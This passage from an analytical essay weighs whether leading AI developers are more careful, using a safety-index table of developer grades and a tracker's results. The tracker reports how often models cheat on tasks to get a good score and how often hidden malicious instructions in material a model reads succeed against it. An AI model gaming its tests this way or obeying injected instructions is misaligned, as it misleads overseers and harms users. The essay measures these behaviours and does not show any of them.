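The Future of Life Institute's index allows a broader comparison. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling very powerful AI. The highest possible score is 4.3. One of the experts was Robert Trager, who helped build several of the formal models of AI races. The index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it leaves out the pauses that summer.

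| Developer | Score | Grade in July 2026 | Grade in December 2025 | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

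The three developers that usually compete for first place have the three best scores, as we would expect if the claim were true. The pattern is weaker among the other developers. xAI has far more computing power than Z.ai but a lower score. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in seven months while it was still behind, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

Part of the gap may come from how the institute collects its evidence. It relies on public documents and a survey, and the five developers that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers can also fill gaps in the public evidence. A secretive developer may therefore score worse than an equally careful one that publishes more. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) says that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves.

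Even a perfect measure of how careful developers are wouldn't show that a lead makes them careful. Money could explain both the lead and the care, since a rich company can afford the best models and a large safety team. Founders' beliefs also affect how careful a company is. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021 partly out of concern about safety, well before the company had a leading model. Care may also help a developer get ahead, if cautious businesses prefer its products or talented researchers prefer to work there.

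Leading companies also have more dangerous capabilities to test and restrict, as Mythos showed. They attract more attention from governments, journalists and the institute, which says it publishes the index partly to put reputational pressure on companies. A company might respond to that pressure however far ahead or behind it is.

The ranking also compares leaders with laggards, while the claim is about the size of the lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are usually weeks apart, so a long lead over each other can't explain their better grades. Their longer lead over developers such as DeepSeek might, but even then, close competition among the three hasn't stopped them from scoring better than everyone else.

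The safety ranking of AI models depends on which danger is tested. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a tracker of safety tests in December 2026. One test measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

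Google came first on resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. Attackers succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. A developer can evidently be among the best on one danger and among the worst on another, though Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon are different models. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests and controls the findings, but its co-founder Zico Kolter joined the board of OpenAI, one of the companies that did well, in 2024.

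Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones in these tests, so comparing American leaders with Chinese laggards is partly comparing closed models with open-weight ones. A company that runs its own model can add filters, watch for misuse and fix faults after release. Once anyone can download a model, its developer has much less control, however far ahead or behind it is.
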